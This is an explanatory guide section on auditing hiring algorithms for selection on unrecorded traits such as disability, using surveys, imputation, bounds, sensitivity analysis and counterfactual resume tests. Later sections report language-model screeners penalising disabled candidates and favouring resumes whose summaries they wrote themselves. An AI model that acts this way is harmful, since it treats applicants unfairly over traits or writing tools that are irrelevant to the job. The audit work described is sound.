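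## Testing for a trait missing from the applicant data

Most employers have no measure of applicants' health or temperament to use in a proxy analysis. An auditor who suspects that a model selects on one of these traits has to collect the data, get it from another source, or work out what they can conclude without it. Each option relies on an assumption that the auditor cannot confirm from the applicant data.

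| Option | What the auditor needs | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey | Answers from some applicants | Applicants who disclose the trait fared like those who have it and don't disclose it |
| Imputation from outside data | A proxy recorded for all applicants, and outside data on how often it goes with the trait | The outside data fit the applicants, and the model treats people with the same proxy value alike, with or without the trait |
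| Bounds | The same data as for imputation | The outside data fit the applicants |
| Sensitivity analysis | An estimate that the missing trait might distort | A limit on how strongly the missing trait acts |
| Proximal causal inference | Two proxies for the trait | Each proxy is related to the other variables only in certain permitted ways |

### Asking applicants

Far fewer employees disclose a disability on their employer's forms than in outside surveys. According to the consulting firm BCG, most organisations report that 4% to 7% of their staff have a disability, but 25% of the nearly 28,000 employees it surveyed in 16 countries reported a disability or a health condition that limits a major life activity. Disability:IN's *2025 Disability Index* (2025), a survey of large companies in eight countries, gives a median disclosure rate of 3.5% for international employees and 4% for new hires.

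Figures for applicants are scarcer. DCI Consulting's *The 2016 Survey Results on Disability Self-Identification Rates* covers a small sample of US federal contractors, which at the time had to invite every applicant to fill in a disability form. On average, 62.8% of applicants completed it, but only 2.48% of all applicants said that they had a disability or had had one in the past.

People seem more willing to tell a colleague about a disability than to disclose it on a form. Deloitte surveyed 10,000 people with disabilities, chronic health conditions or neurodivergence in 2024, and found that 88% had told at least one person at work and 78% had told human resources (Fortune, 2024). But these people already had jobs, and applicants have more to lose by disclosing.

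The wording of the question matters too. In Deloitte's *Disability Inclusion Report*, more than a third of respondents who were completely unable to do at least one physical or cognitive activity did not identify with any of the survey's terms for disability. An auditor interested in fatigue should therefore ask how often people need to rest, not whether they are disabled.

A survey can mislead if the people who disclose a disability are not typical of those who have one. Understood's *Understanding invisible disabilities in the workplace* reports that 62% of employees with a disability say others wouldn't know about it unless told. These people can stay silent more easily than a wheelchair user can. A hiring model based on games may mostly affect people with invisible conditions, so the applicants it harms most could be the least likely to disclose in the survey.

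Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, half of the 2,000 people with the condition have a mild form and half have a severe form. The model selects 30% of the mild cases and 2% of the severe ones, which gives the same overall rate of 16%. If 450 people with the mild form and 50 with the severe form disclose it, the auditor sees 136 of 500 selected, or 27.2%. Everyone else, including the 1,500 who did not disclose the condition, has a selection rate of 3,064 / 9,500, or 32.3%. The impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio is 0.44.

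Timing can also bias the result, but that bias is easier to correct. Suppose the auditor sends the survey after the firm has announced its decisions, and 60% of selected applicants reply but only 20% of rejected ones do. If everyone who replies is honest, the auditor will find that 192 of 528 respondents with the condition were selected, compared with 1,728 of 2,752 without it, for an impact ratio of 0.58. Because the auditor knows both response rates, they can recover the true figures by dividing the selected counts by 0.6 and the rejected counts by 0.2. This works only if applicants with and without the condition were equally likely to reply after the same decision. Sending the survey before the decisions removes the need for the correction.

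American employers now have less reason to ask applicants about disabilities. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) ended the requirement that federal contractors invite applicants and employees to disclose a disability. The department interprets the Americans with Disabilities Act as forbidding employers to ask applicants this before a job offer, even in anonymous surveys. It discontinued the standard disclosure form on September 21, 2026, according to its *Voluntary Self-Identification of Disability Form* page. An auditor may therefore prefer to collect health data from people who are not applying for the job.

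### Borrowing data from other people

An auditor with access to outside records can fill in the missing trait by matching each applicant to their own record, as researchers do with Danish health registers. The matches have to be correct, and people who have never seen a doctor about their condition will look healthy in the records. Few auditors will get access to such records.

In the more realistic case, the auditor has data on two sets of people and cannot match individuals between them. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) analyse this case for lending, medicine and similar decisions in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. The main dataset contains the decisions and a proxy for the missing trait, while the auxiliary dataset contains the proxy and the trait but not the decisions. A proxy here can be anything recorded in both datasets, whether or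 not the model under audit uses it.

The basic assumption is that both datasets are random samples from the same population, but it is enough for the trait to be equally common in both at each value of the proxy. Data from volunteers at a hospital clinic would probably fail even this weaker condition, because a slow typist at a clinic is more likely to be ill than a slow typist who is applying for a job.

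The best outside dataset comes from volunteers who complete the whole application, including any games or recorded interview, and also answer a health questionnaire. The auditor can use their data to estimate how likely the condition is for each combination of inputs, then apply those probabilities to the real applicants. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that the resulting estimate of the difference between groups is unbiased in large samples if the probabilities are based on every input the model uses. This is because applicants with identical inputs get the same decision whether or not they have the condition.

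In practice, a few hundred volunteers are not enough to estimate these probabilities well for a model with dozens of inputs. The argument also applies only to the model's own decision. If a recruiter then reads the applications and notices signs of illness that the model never received, the proxy no longer includes everything that affected the outcome.

### Imputing the missing trait

Most auditors with outside data will have a cruder proxy, which they can use to estimate the missing values, a technique called imputation. American regulators have done this for race, because lenders are not allowed to ask car-loan applicants about it. Their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Regulators used it to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank.

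Suppose the auditor of the 10,000 applications has a yes-or-no proxy for the condition, such as slow typing. Outside data show that 40% of the people flagged by the proxy have the condition, compared with about 11% (800 in 7,000) of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| With the condition | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Selected | 840 | 2,360 | 3,200 |
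| Selected and with the condition | 192 | 128 | 320 |

The auditor knows the first three rows but not the last.

Imputing the more probable label for each person fails here, because even flagged people are more likely than not to be healthy. The auditor would label all 10,000 applicants healthy and have nobody to compare them with.

The alternative is to weight people by probability, so that each flagged applicant counts as 0.4 of a person with the condition and 0.6 of a person without it. The estimated selection rate for people with the condition is then

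(0.4 × 840 + 800/7,000 × 2,360) / 2,000 = (336 + 269.7) / 2,000 = 30.3%,

and for people without it,

(0.6 × 840 + 6,200/7,000 × 2,360) / 8,000 = (504 + 2,090.3) / 8,000 = 32.4%.

The impact ratio is 0.93, although the true one is 0.44.

The calculation goes wrong because it gives ill and healthy applicants with the same flag the same selection rate. Among flagged applicants that rate is 28%, whereas the model really passes 16% of the ill ones and 36% of the healthy ones. Chen and colleagues derive the size of the error. With enough data, the error in a group's estimated selection rate is

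−E[Cov(membership, selection | proxy)] / (the group's share of applicants).

The covariance measures how much group membership and selection vary together among people with the same proxy value. It is 192/3,000 − 0.4 × 0.28 = −0.048 for flagged applicants and about −0.020 for the rest, which averages −0.0286 over all applicants. Dividing that average by 0.2 and reversing the sign gives 0.143, the gap between 30.3% and 16%. So the method understates the disparity whenever the model treats people with the trait worse than others with the same proxy value, the pattern an auditor looking for selection on health expects to find.

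Assigning each person a single label can err in the other direction, overstating the gap between groups. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, which has 70 residents of one race and 30 of another, and rejects everyone in a poor neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% for the first race and 30% for the second. An auditor who assigns all residents to their neighbourhood's majority race gets 100% and 0%. Weighting gives the right rates here because the bank's decision depends only on the neighbourhood.

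Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. Assigning labels by neighbourhood exaggerated the racial gaps in approval, and weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for a label from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without one from 6.5% to 63%.

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness* (2021) proposes a different approach, quantification, which estimates how common a trait is in a group without deciding who has it. A simple version starts from the proxy's error rates. In the example, slow typing flags 60% of people with the condition (1,200 of 2,000) and 22.5% of people without it (1,800 of 8,000). Of those selected, 840 of 3,200, or 26.25%, are flagged. If p is the share of selected people with the condition, then

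0.60p + 0.225(1 − p) = 0.2625,

so p = 0.0375 / 0.375 = 10%. That is 320 people, and the impact ratio comes out at 0.44.

Quantification gives the right answer in this example because its assumption holds. Among people with the condition, slow typing is equally common in those selected and those rejected, and the same is true among people without the condition. If the model itself penalised slow typing, selected people would be less likely to type slowly whether or not they had the condition, and quantification's estimate would be wrong. Weighting would be right if slow typing were the model's only source of information about health. The first three rows of the table are compatible with both assumptions, so the auditor needs to know how the model works to choose between 0.93 and 0.44.

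### Calculating bounds

Kallus and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot determine the disparity between two groups from two unmatched datasets unless the proxy perfectly predicts the trait or the decision, or the auditor makes a strong assumption. More data of the same kind won't help. They therefore recommend reporting the whole range of disparities that fit the data.

The range follows from counting. Suppose n people have the same proxy value, c of them have the condition, and the model selects s. The number who have the condition and were selected must lie between

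max(0, c + s − n) and min(c, s).

The lower limit is above zero only if the two groups are so large that they have to overlap. The upper limit is the size of the smaller group.

With the weak proxy, the data are consistent both with a model that rejects every applicant with the condition and with one that strongly favours them. The number of flagged applicants who have the condition and are selected is between max(0, 1,200 + 840 − 3,000) = 0 and min(1,200, 840) = 840. Among the rest, it is between max(0, 800 + 2,360 − 7,000) = 0 and min(800, 2,360) = 800. In total, between 0 and 1,640 of the people selected have the condition. At the lower limit, the impact ratio is 0. At the upper limit, the model selects 1,640 of the 2,000 people with the condition (82%) and 1,560 of the 8,000 without it (19.5%), a ratio of 4.2. (The ratio can exceed 1 because the denominator here is always the selection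 rate for people without the condition.)

Now suppose the auditor has a much more accurate proxy, such as a validated medical screening test. It flags 2,100 applicants, of whom 1,890 have the condition and 378 were selected. Of the 7,900 applicants it does not flag, 110 have the condition and 2,822 were selected.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest selected with the condition | 1,890 + 378 − 2,100 = 168 | 0 | 168 |
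| Most selected with the condition | 378 | 110 | 488 |

At the lower limit, the selection rates are 168 / 2,000 = 8.4% for people with the condition and 3,032 / 8,000 = 37.9% for the others, a ratio of 0.22. At the upper limit, they are 488 / 2,000 = 24.4% and 2,712 / 8,000 = 33.9%, a ratio of 0.72. Every value in the range is below 0.8, so the auditor can report a breach of the four-fifths rule without knowing whether any individual applicant has the condition. Weighting with the same proxy gives 0.54, which is closer to the true ratio than before but still too high.

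A proxy this good is rare. It finds 94.5% of people with the condition, and nine in ten of the people it flags have it, compared with 7.5% of those flagged by the earlier hypothetical typing test. Kallus and colleagues also got mixed results from real data. Their bounds were wide for mortgage lending, where they used location and income as proxies for race, and narrow for doses of the drug warfarin, where they had genetic proxies.

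The auditor can also narrow the bounds with a proxy that predicts the decision instead of the trait. If the volunteers' data include their scores from the hiring model, the auditor can use the score as the proxy. Everyone above the cut-off passes and everyone below it fails, so the upper and lower bounds are equal. This is another reason to pay volunteers to complete the real application.

The bounds also depend on the quality of the auxiliary data. Their calculation assumes that the figure of 1,890 in 2,100 is exact, but if it comes from 200 flagged volunteers, the true share could easily be four percentage points higher or lower. Kallus and colleagues provide confidence intervals that widen the bounds to allow for this. Confidence intervals cannot correct for systematic differences between the volunteers and the applicants.

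### Assuming a limit on the missing trait

Bounds of 0 to 4.2 include absurd cases, such as a model that selects as many flagged applicants as possible from among the ill. An auditor can exclude such cases by assuming a limit and then varying it, as in sensitivity analysis.

For the weak proxy, let k be the selection rate of people with the condition divided by that of people without it, among applicants with the same flag status. Weighting assumes that k is 1. For any k, the selection rate of people without the condition is 840 / (1,800 + 1,200k) among flagged applicants and 2,360 / (6,200 + 800k) among unflagged applicants. Multiplying each rate by k gives the rate for people with the condition, and the auditor can then add up the results.

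| Assumed k | Impact ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 0.44 | 0.44 |

The ratio falls below 0.8 when k is less than about 0.84. The auditor can then ask whether the model plausibly marks ill people down by at least 16% compared with healthy people who type at the same speed. This doesn't prove a breach, but it gives the auditor a narrower and clearer question than whether the model selects on health.

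*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) presents a more general method for regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others fixed. The auditor can apply the method to the target variable to investigate why the model learned to use an input. It isn't suitable for the model's score, because the recorded inputs completely determine the score and leave nothing for a missing trait to explain.

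Suppose a matching model trained on performance ratings penalises employment gaps. Incumbents with a gap are rated 0.20 points lower, on average, than incumbents without one who have the same recorded qualifications. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty due to chance, is 0.05, and the regression has 1,000 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of incumbents minus the number of inputs. Gaps may themselves lower ratings, perhaps because skills fade. Or poor health may cause both gaps and low ratings, in which case the model has used gaps as a proxy for health.

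Let R²_D be the share of the remaining variation in gaps that health explains, and R²_Y the share of the remaining variation in ratings that it explains. "Remaining" means after accounting for the recorded qualifications and, for ratings, the gap as well. The largest bias health could cause is

standard error × √[degrees of freedom × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)].

If health explains 5% of the variation in gaps and 10% of the variation in ratings, it could account for 0.05 × √(1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.95) = 0.11 points, a little over half of the 0.20.

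Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the result in a robustness value, the strength at which a missing trait that is equally related to both variables could reduce the estimate to zero. With f = |estimate / standard error| / √(degrees of freedom), it is

½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²].

Here f = 4 / √1,000 = 0.126, and the robustness value is 11.9%. If health explains less than 11.9% of the remaining variation in both gaps and ratings, it can't account for the whole difference. For comparison, a missing variable would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to account for the whole of one estimate in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026).

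The method makes no assumption about how the missing trait is distributed, and allows for several missing traits acting together non-linearly. The auditor still has to judge how strong the missing trait could plausibly be, and a common approach is to compare it with a recorded one. If age explains 3% of the remaining variation in both gaps and ratings, health would have to be about four times as strong as age to account for the whole difference. But *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the relative importance of recorded and missing variables can be defined in many ways, each leading to a different check. An auditor could choose the one that gives the preferred answer, so it is better to choose a definition in advance.

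Two recent fairness studies use sensitivity analysis, though neither concerns hiring. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) uses Cinelli and Hazlett's software to estimate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both ADHD and students' results to cancel the observed difference. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that auditors report results over a range of assumed strengths for such a factor. In one example, a system was non-compliant if a measure of harm exceeded 0.05. The lower confidence limit for that measure was about 0.21 even under the strongest hidden influence considered, so the system was still ruled non-compliant.

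The researchers in both studies had an easier task than an auditor looking for selection on health, because they knew who had ADHD or who was female. For them, the missing variable was only a possible source of error. When the missing variable is the suspected trait itself, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong its effect would need to be to explain the results, but not whether it is that strong.

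### Using two proxies for one unmeasured cause

Proximal causal inference tries to remove the influence of an unmeasured variable by using two imperfect proxies for it. According to *ProximalFM* (2026), one proxy may be directly related to the treatment (the variable whose effect the researcher wants to estimate) and the other to the outcome, but both must carry information about the unmeasured variable.

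In the example, the treatment A is an employment gap, the outcome Y is the performance rating, and the unmeasured variable U is ill health. The treatment-side proxy, Z, could be absences in a previous job, which may have led to the gap. The outcome-side proxy, W, could be how many seconds slower a person is by the end of a long test. Suppose the incumbents' averages are as follows.

| Employment gap | Previous absences | Average slowdown | Average rating |
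|---|---|---|---|
| No | Few | 2.5 seconds | 69 |
| No | Many | 3.5 seconds | 67 |
| Yes | Few | 4.0 seconds | 65 |
| Yes | Many | 5.0 seconds | 63 |

Among people with the same number of absences, those with a gap are rated 4 points lower. To separate out the effect of health, an auditor first compares people with the same gap status. Those with many absences slow down by one second more than those with few, and their ratings are 2 points lower. If absences in an old job don't themselves affect ratings in the new one, ill health must account for this difference, so each extra second of slowdown indicates enough ill health to lower the rating by 2 points.

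People with a gap slow down by 1.5 seconds more than people without one. At 2 points per second, ill health therefore accounts for 3 of the 4 points, which leaves 1 point for the gap itself. The auditor could conclude that the model learned to penalise gaps mostly because they indicate ill health, although nobody recorded anyone's health.

This simple calculation assumes that the effects are linear. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states the general conditions, where X stands for the other recorded variables and ⊥ means "is independent of":

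- Y(a) ⊥ A | U, X. Among people with the same health and recorded characteristics, having a gap is unrelated to the rating they would get with or without one.
- Y ⊥ Z | A, U, X. Absences are related to ratings only through health, gaps and the recorded characteristics. This fails if supervisors see the old absence record and mark people down for it.
- W ⊥ (A, Z) | U, X. Among equally healthy people with the same recorded characteristics, slowdown is unrelated to gaps and absences. This fails if people who have been out of work slow down more because they are out of practice.

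Both proxies must also vary enough with health. If people with many absences slowed down by only 0.05 seconds more than the others, the auditor would have to divide one tiny difference by another, and chance could produce almost any answer. Jung (2026) notes in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* that this kind of estimation becomes especially hard with many proxies. Jung's alternative learns a short summary of all the proxies that makes people with and without the treatment comparable, without requiring the researcher to assign each proxy a role.

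Both proxies must also reflect the same missing cause. If the absences came from caring for children and the slowdown from poor eyesight, the calculation would correct for neither. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) warns that invalid proxies bias the result, and suggests that valid ones are harder to find on the treatment side than on the outcome side. Its method allows some treatment-side proxies to be invalid, but the researcher must state a minimum number of valid ones.

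Proximal inference has rarely been used in fairness auditing. The closest application is probably *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026), which separates the routes by which one variable affects another when a common cause is missing from the data. Its example is a study of preterm birth, in which the missing cause may be exposure to violence and racism that researchers did not record. An auditor could use the same approach to separate the effect that a gap has on ratings through skills from its other effects on ratings, but would first need to find two proxies for health that meet the conditions in a dataset that an employer compiled for other purposes.

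## Changing applications and comparing the scores

An auditor who can submit applications to a hiring model can test it without knowing anything about real applicants' health or temperament. The auditor changes one detail that suggests such a trait and checks whether the score changes. Social scientists call this a correspondence experiment and have used it on human employers for decades, sending out matched applications and comparing the replies.

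### Running the test

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model marks applicants down for signs of depression. The test has six steps:

1. Choose a signal, a piece of content that suggests the trait and that real applicants might include, such as volunteering for a depression charity.
2. Make matched pairs. One version of each resume mentions the depression charity, and the other mentions the same work for a wildlife charity. If the second version mentioned no volunteering, the result would mix the effect of depression with the effect of volunteering.
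3. Randomise the other content. Names, layouts and job histories vary from pair to pair but stay the same within each pair. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, also include unqualified candidates, to see whether a signal can push an unsuitable person onto the shortlist.
4. Check that the model can detect the signal. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked language models to state the race and gender of the fictitious applicants they had created. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones.
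5. Score every version several times.
6. Compare the scores, the rankings and the decisions at the employer's cut-off.

The last step needs all three comparisons because edits with the same average effect on scores can affect decisions differently. An edit that lowers every score by one point has the same average effect as an edit that lowers one score in twenty by 20 points, but the first edit changes the decision only for applicants who were less than a point above the cut-off.

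Repeated scoring matters because some models give different answers to identical inputs. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 unchanged CVs from 11 occupations seven times with each of four models. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol generate text, while JEV and Laya are "decision models", which output probabilities for a fixed set of answers. For each occupation, the researchers compared the top five candidates in each run with the top five by average score. On average, a run's top five left out 29.6% of the candidates in the top five by average score with GPT-6 Luna, 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.9% with JEV and none with Laya.

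They then added one line to the top of each CV, giving either a name or the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Half of the CVs that GPT-6 Luna had shortlisted dropped out when the line said the candidate was Asian, but 39% dropped out when it said "White", and about 30% changed with no edit, so the first figure alone is not strong evidence of bias against Asian candidates. Neither GPT-6 model showed a statistically significant change in average score. JEV's scores did, probably because they are steadier, but no change exceeded 0.37 points on a 100-point scale.

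Laya gave identical results on every run, yet almost any added line moved a CV down the ranking, by up to two places on average. Even lines that named the reference group, such as men or white candidates, had this effect. An auditor should therefore compare two edited versions with each other, not an edited version with the original.

The number of pairs needed depends on this noise. GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of 4.11 points, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.11 = 5.8 points. An auditor who tested only one pair could not distinguish a real two-point penalty from noise. Over 572 pairs, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 5.8/√572 = 0.24 points, and the same penalty would be obvious. To measure one applicant's penalty to within about a point, the auditor would have to score each version of the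 CV about 34 times.

### The effect of a signal and the effect of a trait

Let s(1, c) be the score of a resume with the signal and s(0, c) its score without, where c is everything else on the resume. The test estimates the average of

s(1, c) − s(0, c)

over the resumes used. This is a causal effect, because the auditor decided which version contained the signal. But it is the effect of the signal, which can be very different from the disadvantage of real applicants who have the trait.

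Suppose applicants with depression score 8 points lower than others on average. Only 5% of them mention a depression charity, nobody else does, and the mention lowers an applicant's score by 10 points. The test correctly measures an effect of 10 points, but the mention accounts for only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points of the 8-point gap. The other 7.5 points come from something else, perhaps employment gaps or the wording of answers. If the developer stops the mention from affecting scores, the test will show no effect, but applicants with depression will still score 7.5 points lower on average.

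Gaebler and colleagues found a similar problem in the real resumes and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple classifier could still predict both traits quite accurately. A model that deletes names before scoring would pass any test based on changing names, even if it treated people differently because of the subtler signs that remain.

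Ul Haq and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit has the same limit, because real CVs can reveal a trait through schools, affiliations or career gaps. They also left out disability, so their audit provides little evidence about whether any of the four models selects on health.

Results also go out of date. The eight models that Gaebler and colleagues tested, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, mostly gave women and minority applicants moderately higher scores, while some other studies of that period found the opposite. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 paired postings each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between model generations. An auditor should test the employer's current version, and test again after each update.

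### Irrelevant changes that alter personality scores

An auditor can also change details that should not affect the score, such as the file format. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes such an audit of Crystal and Humantic AI, which predict personality from resumes or LinkedIn profiles. Recruiters can use both systems as matching models by specifying an ideal candidate, who may be a current employee, and ranking applicants by their similarity to that person.

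The researchers first listed changes that are harmless under the assumptions built into the vendors' products. They then collected material from 94 graduate students at New York University, made versions that differed by one of these changes, and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. For decisions about individuals, they wanted a correlation of at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95, a standard they took from psychological testing. The table gives the range of correlations across the personality traits each system scores.

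| Change | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same resume, scored a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| PDF replaced by raw text (Crystal) or a Word file (Humantic AI) | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the resume | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the resume | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |

The last figure for Humantic AI comes from only 27 students, those whose original resumes did not mention LinkedIn. Humantic AI scored the versions with and without a LinkedIn address about four months apart, but time probably does not explain most of the difference between their scores, because the results after one month were stable.

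In Crystal, two students' "steadiness" scores rose from around 30 to around 60 out of 100 when the resume was a PDF instead of raw text, and two other students' scores fell by a similar amount. But the median score for each trait hardly changed, so a comparison of averages would have missed the problem.

Humantic AI was sensitive to a LinkedIn address because, when a resume contained one, the software took information from the LinkedIn profile and linked it permanently to the email address on the resume. When the researchers later submitted documents that were blank except for one of these email addresses, the software returned the same personality profile.

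The audit ended in September 2021, so both companies have had five years to change their software. The method is still useful because it requires no data on protected attributes and can reveal unexpected criteria such as file format.

### Resumes that disclose a disability

An early test on a language model found a large penalty for disability. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank a CV against an enhanced version, which added disability-related awards and memberships, for a real student researcher vacancy. The enhanced CV came first in only a quarter of 60 trials, according to ScienceBlog. After the researchers gave GPT-4 written instructions to avoid bias against disabled people, the enhanced CV came first in 37 of 60, according to the University of Washington (2024). Even then, the version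 that mentioned autism came first in only three of its ten trials, and the one that mentioned depression in only two.

If the two CVs were equally good, we would expect about 30 out of 60 by chance, and 15 is far below that. The figures for single conditions are much weaker evidence, since a fair coin gives three heads or fewer in ten tosses about 17% of the time.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports a far larger test with newer models. For each of 177 occupations, the researchers generated 100 candidates from American labour-market data and wrote eight versions of every resume, one for each combination of two genders, two races, and a stated disability or none. They drew 400 pairs per occupation and asked each of 29 models to choose one candidate from each pair. The two candidates always had different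 qualifications, so the researchers used regression to separate the effect of disability from the effects of education, skills and experience.

On average, the 20 models trained to follow instructions selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates, though some models favoured disabled candidates. In earlier experiments on human employers, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is rough, because an employer can reply to both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one.

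The penalty is also much smaller than in the GPT-4 test, but better models may explain only part of the difference, because the two tests also added different information. Glazko and colleagues added awards and memberships to a CV, whereas Wang and colleagues added a standard block of demographic information that stated whether the candidate had a disability.

Wang and colleagues also compared ten instruction-following models with their versions from before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training increased the disability penalty by 152%, which implies a rise from about 3% to 8%. The weights on qualifications rose by even more, 235% to 352%, so disability mattered less relative to a candidate's qualifications even though its absolute effect grew.

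### Language models that favour their own writing

A language model may also select on whether a language model wrote the resume. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models became common. They had several models write an opening summary for each resume based on the rest of its text, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. Both summaries described the same person, and they controlled for length, vocabulary, tone and other measures of writing quality.

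The five larger models that showed the strongest effect were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human-written one. GPT-4o's gap was 82 points, which means it chose its own summary 91% of the time. The researchers also hired 18 people to judge a sample of pairs. Three models checked against these judgments still favoured their own summaries where the judges thought the human-written one was better.

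It is less clear that the models favour their own writing over that of other models. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. The criterion may often be closer to a preference for model-written text in general than for the screening model's own text. Either way, it rewards applicants for their choice of writing tool, which a demographic audit would not list.

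Xu and colleagues simulated the effect of self-preference in 24 occupations by having a model shortlist four of ten resumes, five with human-written summaries and five with its own. Candidates with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 points to 61 and LLaMA 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Taking a majority vote with two small models that showed little self-preference reduced the two larger models' scores to 30 and 23, respectively.

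The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Even so, if an auditor uses the same model to write and score the test resumes, the model's tendency to score its own style higher can distort the comparison. Yashwant and colleagues recommend using models from different families for the two tasks.

### Auditing one decision at a time

Most of these tests estimate an average, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring the application, changing its protected attributes and their known proxies to the values of the advantaged group, and scoring it again. The shift is

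Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where x′ is the changed application. A negative shift means that the original values lowered the score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the protected attributes and proxies changed the decision.

Barach tested the method on a model trained on Adult, a census dataset in which the "successful" people are those who earn more than $50,000. The protected inputs were sex, race and being over 40, and changing them altered 8% of decisions. Ranking decisions by the size of the shift identified the altered ones with a ROC area of 0.963. The ROC area is the probability that a randomly chosen altered decision ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking by membership of a disadvantaged group gave 0.672, and by closeness to the cut-off gave 0.883.

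Barach defines an altered decision by the same change and rescoring that produce the shift, so the 0.963 isn't evidence that the method finds discrimination established in some other way. An auditor who has both scores also doesn't need a ranking to see which decisions changed.

In one example, a rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change. The accompanying explanation attributed 21.5 points of the 38.2-point increase to sex (9.8), age (7.2) and race (4.5). The explanation comes from a simpler linear approximation of the model, so an applicant could receive a correct finding but an incomplete list of reasons.

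Reversing every altered decision raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to only 0.449, because the method does not change education or working hours, which are also correlated with sex. The method also misses any proxy that nobody has listed, so the auditor would first need to find it, perhaps with a program that searches for signals to test.

### Pairs that mislead

Some comparisons give a model only the trait to choose by. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked five small language models to choose among three candidates with the same name, gender and race. One candidate had declared a disability, one had declared none, and one had declined to answer. The prompt described their qualifications as similar and included no resumes. All five models most often chose the candidate who had declared no disability.

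That is good evidence that the models associate disability with lower suitability, but poor evidence of how much disability would matter in a real shortlist, because the models had nothing else to base a choice on. Wang and colleagues used pairs in which qualifications also differed, which is closer to a recruiter's task.

Other edits change several things at once. The enhanced CVs in the GPT-4 test disclosed a disability, added an award and showed an interest in disability issues. In one explanation, GPT-4 wrote that a candidate with depression had an "additional focus on DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and personal challenges". The low ranking could therefore reflect a penalty for illness, for activism or for both. A third CV with a comparable award related to another cause would help to separate the two penalties.

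For some signals, no edit can change one thing alone. Take an employment gap:

years since graduation = years worked + years out of work.

If the auditor adds a two-year employment gap, the applicant must either have two years' less experience or have graduated two years earlier, which suggests an older person. The auditor can make both versions. If the score falls by a similar amount in each, the gap itself is the more likely cause, though having less experience and seeming older could happen to lower the score equally.

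### Changing recorded games and speech

Editing a CV doesn't change an applicant's measured reaction time or speech rhythm, so an auditor has to change the recording or the features the software extracts from it. The auditor can adapt Barach's procedure by keeping a real applicant's data, replacing the suspect feature with another value, and rescoring. Barach applied the procedure to census and criminal-justice data, so using it on games or speech would be an extension.

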